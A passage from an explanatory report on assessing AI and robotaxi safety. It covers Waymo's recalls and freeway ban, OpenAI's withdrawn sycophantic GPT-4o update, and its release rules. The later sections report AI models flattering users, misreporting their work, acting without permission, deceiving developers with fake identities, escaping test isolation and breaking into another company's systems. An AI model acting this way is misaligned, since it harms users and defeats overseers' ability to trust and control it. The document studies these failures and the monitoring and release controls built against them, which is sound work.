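Cruise also failed to report the event fully, and NHTSA imposed a consent order, a legally binding settlement, on the company. California withdrew Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. Cruise had not released enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate. Crash statistics for any company also depend on its honesty, because the data come from its own reports.

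Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove past it, which is illegal even if no crash follows. Waymo told NHTSA that it had corrected the software on all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a review in November 2026 to find out whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update.

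Even with that majority, the update may have lowered the incident rate, because Waymo's mileage was growing fast. If 45 incidents occurred in 50 million miles before the update and 55 in 100 million miles after it, the rate would have fallen by 39%. Even that would be a poor result, because the recall was supposed to fix the fault. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is weak evidence, since a car gets a citation only if someone sees the violation and pursues it. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drives past. To show that this share is below 1 in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

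In the most serious regulatory action of 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from state freeways, which Waymo's crash comparison leaves out. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 5 November, three more entered a construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another appeared to try to get past police who were slowing traffic.

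California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles later that month because of problems with closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

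The regulator was right not to wait for a crash. Three cars made the same mistake at one site, so the fault was probably in the shared software, and construction workers were at risk whenever a taxi reached a similar closure. An 82% reduction in injuries on city streets does not excuse a specific fault on a different kind of road.

### The safety case

Since crash data arrive late and cover only what has already happened, companies also need an argument for safety before launch. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Building one for freeway driving might involve these steps:

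1. The company defines the setting, including the roads, speeds and weather in which the car may drive itself. Engineers call this the operational design domain.
2. It lists the hazards in that setting, such as entering a closed lane.
3. It sets an acceptance criterion for each hazard, such as no more than one wrong entry per 1,000 closures.
4. It gathers evidence from simulations, closed tracks and road tests with a safety driver.
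5. Reviewers who did not build the system check whether the evidence meets the criteria and look for hazards that the list omits.
6. After launch, the company compares what happens on the road with what the case predicted and corrects the case if they differ.

Waymo says it follows a process of this kind for each release. It also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This provides some evidence about deaths without waiting for any to occur, but it covers only crashes that human drivers cause, so it would not reveal a tendency to drive past school buses.

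A safety case is therefore only as good as its list of hazards, and a company that writes its own case also chooses its own criteria. Required test mileage can't replace a safety case, since it can reveal gross faults but can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. California's 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles, a limit about 15 times the human rate of police-reported crashes in the IIHS study.

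### Operating limits and reasons to withdraw

Limits on where and when a car may drive keep it within the conditions its evidence covers. Snow, freeways and unfamiliar cities each carry a risk of distribution shift, the problem hospitals found with the Epic sepsis model, so each new setting needs its own safety case and crash data. Waymo's crash comparison covers five metropolitan areas, none with much snow, although the company operates in 15.

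New software raises a similar problem. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse, so years of good results could mask a bad update. To detect one, the company could set a limit on recent crashes. At its present rate, it should have about 13 injury crashes in 20 million miles, which it drives in roughly five weeks. If it agreed to stop and investigate at 25, it would have a false alarm in about 1 in 340 such periods. If an update doubled the crash rate, crashes would reach the limit within one period about two times in three.

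Rare and severe hazards need a stricter trigger for restrictions, because waiting for a pattern could mean waiting for several deaths. A single entry into a construction zone where people are working could be enough to suspend freeway driving, while the cars continue on city streets. California's order restricts Waymo in this way, but it came almost six months after similar incidents on 18 May. Earlier restrictions and corrections had not solved the problem.

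The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. To show a rate below one wrong entry per 1,000 closures, if that were the target, the company would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake. In California, it would have to collect this evidence in simulation, on closed tracks or, if the state allows it, with a driver at the wheel, because its driverless cars can no longer go where the closures are.

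## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

All ChatGPT users rely on the same few models, so a bad update can spread quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and encouraged their harmful ideas. The update had done well in the company's tests, including an A/B test with real users.

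Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues people's approval, for example through flattery, without improving its answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

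OpenAI first explained the episode in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Later that week it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gave details of the training and tests. The software developer Simon Willison found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a system outage (Willison, 2025).

### A reward for approval

OpenAI updates a chatbot's behaviour in three steps:

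1. Developers start with a base model, which has already learned to predict text.
2. They train it on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, and several reward signals rate them. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The reward signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

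Two changes can together make a model flatter users even if neither would do so alone. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and the main reward signal scores a candid answer three points above a flattering one. Users' ratings add two points to the flattering answer, and another change adds two more. Either change alone leaves the candid answer one point ahead, but with both, the flattering answer leads by one point and training pushes the model towards flattery.

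Users press the thumbs-up button before they know how ChatGPT's advice turned out. Someone who quits a job because ChatGPT praised their business idea may regret it a year later, but their thumbs-up is already in the training data. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Booking.com's hotel recommender had a similar fault, attracting more clicks but fewer bookings.

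*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this conflict from three experiments with 2,405 people. After talking to a sycophantic model about a personal dispute, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The experiments show that people can rate worse advice more highly, but they were too short to show whether participants later regretted the advice.

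### Good results and a bad feeling

Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no pre-launch test measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

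OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable test results and a few experts' impressions. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Following the numbers is often sensible, since experts' hunches are often wrong too, but OpenAI could have measured whether the testers' impression was right. It could have given both versions a few hundred prompts from people with bad plans or false beliefs. Reviewers could then have counted how often each version encouraged the user, without knowing which version wrote each answer.

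### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

An A/B test estimates differences only in what the company records. If flattery earns more approval, the harm can even appear as a success. Suppose that 5% of rated answers concern risky plans, and that users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the answers that encourage these plans and 50% of the candid ones. If a new model encourages 60% of the risky plans instead of 10%, and is no better or worse at anything else, its overall thumbs-up rate rises by one percentage point.

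| Per 100,000 rated answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up on ordinary questions | 76,000 of 95,000 | 76,000 of 95,000 |
| Risky plans encouraged | 500 of 5,000 | 3,000 of 5,000 |
| Thumbs-up on answers about risky plans | 2,700 of 5,000 | 3,700 of 5,000 |
| Thumbs-up overall | 78.7% | 79.7% |

The overall gain is more than five standard errors, and all of it comes from encouraging risky plans. A larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Reviewers who read 100 conversations about risky plans from each group would see the model encourage the plan in about 10 from one group and 60 from the other.

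### How a company can block a release

OpenAI released the update to all users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, then monitored it over the weekend. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI already had release conditions for severe risks such as cyberattacks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model whose capabilities reach a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but can't block a release on its own, because the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

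Personality had no comparable thresholds. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence is a proxy metric or testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, a trial phase for volunteers. These promises make it easier to object, but without a numerical limit, staff still have to argue about each case while the company waits to launch.

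### A worked release rule

Suppose an update increases engagement by 2%, raising the share of users who return the next day from 50% to 51%. The guardrail metric is the share of users who have a harmful conversation in a week, such as one where the model encourages self-harm. It rises from 0.10% to 0.13%. Greater use explains little of that increase, because 2% more use would raise the rate only to about 0.102%.

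The company sets a margin, which is the largest increase it would accept, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did for interval cancers. It releases the update if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is below the margin, blocks it if the whole interval is above the margin, and otherwise keeps testing. The table shows the decisions for three margins, in percentage points.

| Users per group | Harmful cases, old and new | 95% interval for the increase, in points | Margin 0.02 | Margin 0.05 | Margin 0.10 |
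|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 and 13 | −0.064 to 0.124 | Keep testing | Keep testing | Keep testing |
| 100,000 | 100 and 130 | 0.000 to 0.060 | Keep testing | Keep testing | Release |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 and 1,300 | 0.021 to 0.039 | Block | Release | Release |

With a million users per group, the increase is almost certainly real, and whether the update passes depends on the margin. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update. At that scale, a margin of 0.02 percentage points would allow 100,000 more people a week to have a harmful conversation, and a margin of 0.10 points would allow 500,000.

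If a company blocked updates only when the harm was statistically significant, a harmful update would be more likely to pass a smaller test. With 10,000 users per group, the p-value is about 0.5, so the update would pass. The sample-size formula used for Booking.com's experiments gives about 40,000 users per group to reliably detect the gain in engagement, but about 200,000 to detect the increase in harm. A test with only enough users to detect the engagement gain would detect the harm about a quarter of the time.

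The rule also needs an absolute limit. If each update may add just under 0.02 points, five updates in a row can almost double the original rate of 0.10%. A complete rule might read:

The company gives the update to 1% of users for a week and keeps a random control group of the same size on the old version. The whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in the share of users with a harmful conversation must lie below 0.02 percentage points. The share itself must also stay below 0.12%, whatever the old version's rate. Higher engagement cannot offset a failure to meet either limit. The head of safety can block the release, and the company restores the old version at once if the share exceeds 0.15% in any later week.

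With 500 million users, the first stage would include 5 million people and give an interval of 0.026 to 0.034 points, so the company would block the update. About 1,500 more people would have had a harmful conversation that week, compared with 150,000 more after a full release.

Nobody can read the conversations of millions of users, so the company would need a classifier to find the harmful ones. If it caught 80% of the affected users and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, about half of its flags would be wrong, because harmful conversations are so rare, and the measured increase would be 0.024 points instead of 0.03. Reviewers would therefore have to check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and the company would have to correct the estimate before comparing it with the margin.

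### Measuring sycophancy

Studies measure sycophancy in different ways, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three models' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenge in 58.2% of cases, which led to a correct answer in 43.5% of all cases and a wrong one in 14.7%. Training a model simply to resist challenges might therefore make it less accurate.

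Personal advice seldom has one correct answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with people. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer 51% of the time when given posts from an online forum whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Forum readers may be harsher than a good adviser, which would exaggerate the difference.

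*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) included a test that doesn't depend on knowing who is right. The researchers described a moral conflict to a model from one person's side and then from the other's. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on an offline test and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In a preliminary measurement on real conversations, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Those percentages do not show how much sycophancy remained, which depends on the starting rate. If 10% of answers had been sycophantic before, a 69% reduction would leave about 3%.

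The models behind all of these figures have since been replaced, but the methods can still serve as guardrail metrics. Reliably detecting a rise in sycophantic answers from 5% to 8% takes about 1,100 test prompts for each version, far fewer than the users an A/B test needs to detect a rare harm. But if the prompts don't resemble what people really ask, the model may do well on the test and still flatter its users.

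### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it had become worse in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

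In early 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. In 2026, it stopped a major release because the model did poorly on such tests, even though it was more capable. That July, one of the company's research models had escaped its isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that new safeguards would guide the pace of development. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the stricter requirements for training, testing and release that the company had adopted after the incident.

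Under these requirements, a model must pass a safety review before employees use it for ordinary work, and another before its public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes two kinds of test run before employees use the model. One checks for specific faults, such as getting around security restrictions. The other replays records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. Replaying real work should reveal faults that invented prompts miss, but it covers only the kinds of task employees have already tried.

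Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful only if the predecessor was safe enough. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour in real use might differ, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

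Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes these findings and argues that governments should assess such models, because a private company gains from releasing them and its competitors may be less careful. The April 2025 launch supports part of this argument, since OpenAI put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts. But an outside regulator might still have missed the fault, because nobody had a launch test for sycophancy. The regulator would have needed the power to demand new tests as well as to block a release.

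A company also needs people who are ready to use its controls. OpenAI can now stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. But on 20 September 2026, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation, and most of the delay in stopping it came before the shutdown. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours.

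OpenAI planned to build later versions on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on deception.

### Eight states sue

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws and accuse the company of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety.

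OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

These are allegations, and the sycophantic update of April 2025 was in use for only a few days, so it could explain at most a few of the harms. But the states' main complaint is about the same conflict between agreeable answers and good ones. In its own account of the update, OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which may help the states show that the company knew about the risk.

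Individual tragedies can show that ChatGPT caused harm, but not how often it does so, and a list of safeguards does not show how well they work. Even if only 0.1% of 500 million weekly users had a harmful conversation, that would be 500,000 people. More useful evidence would be the rate of harmful answers to teenagers before and after each safeguard, measured in a randomised test, along with records of what OpenAI knew when it described ChatGPT as safe.
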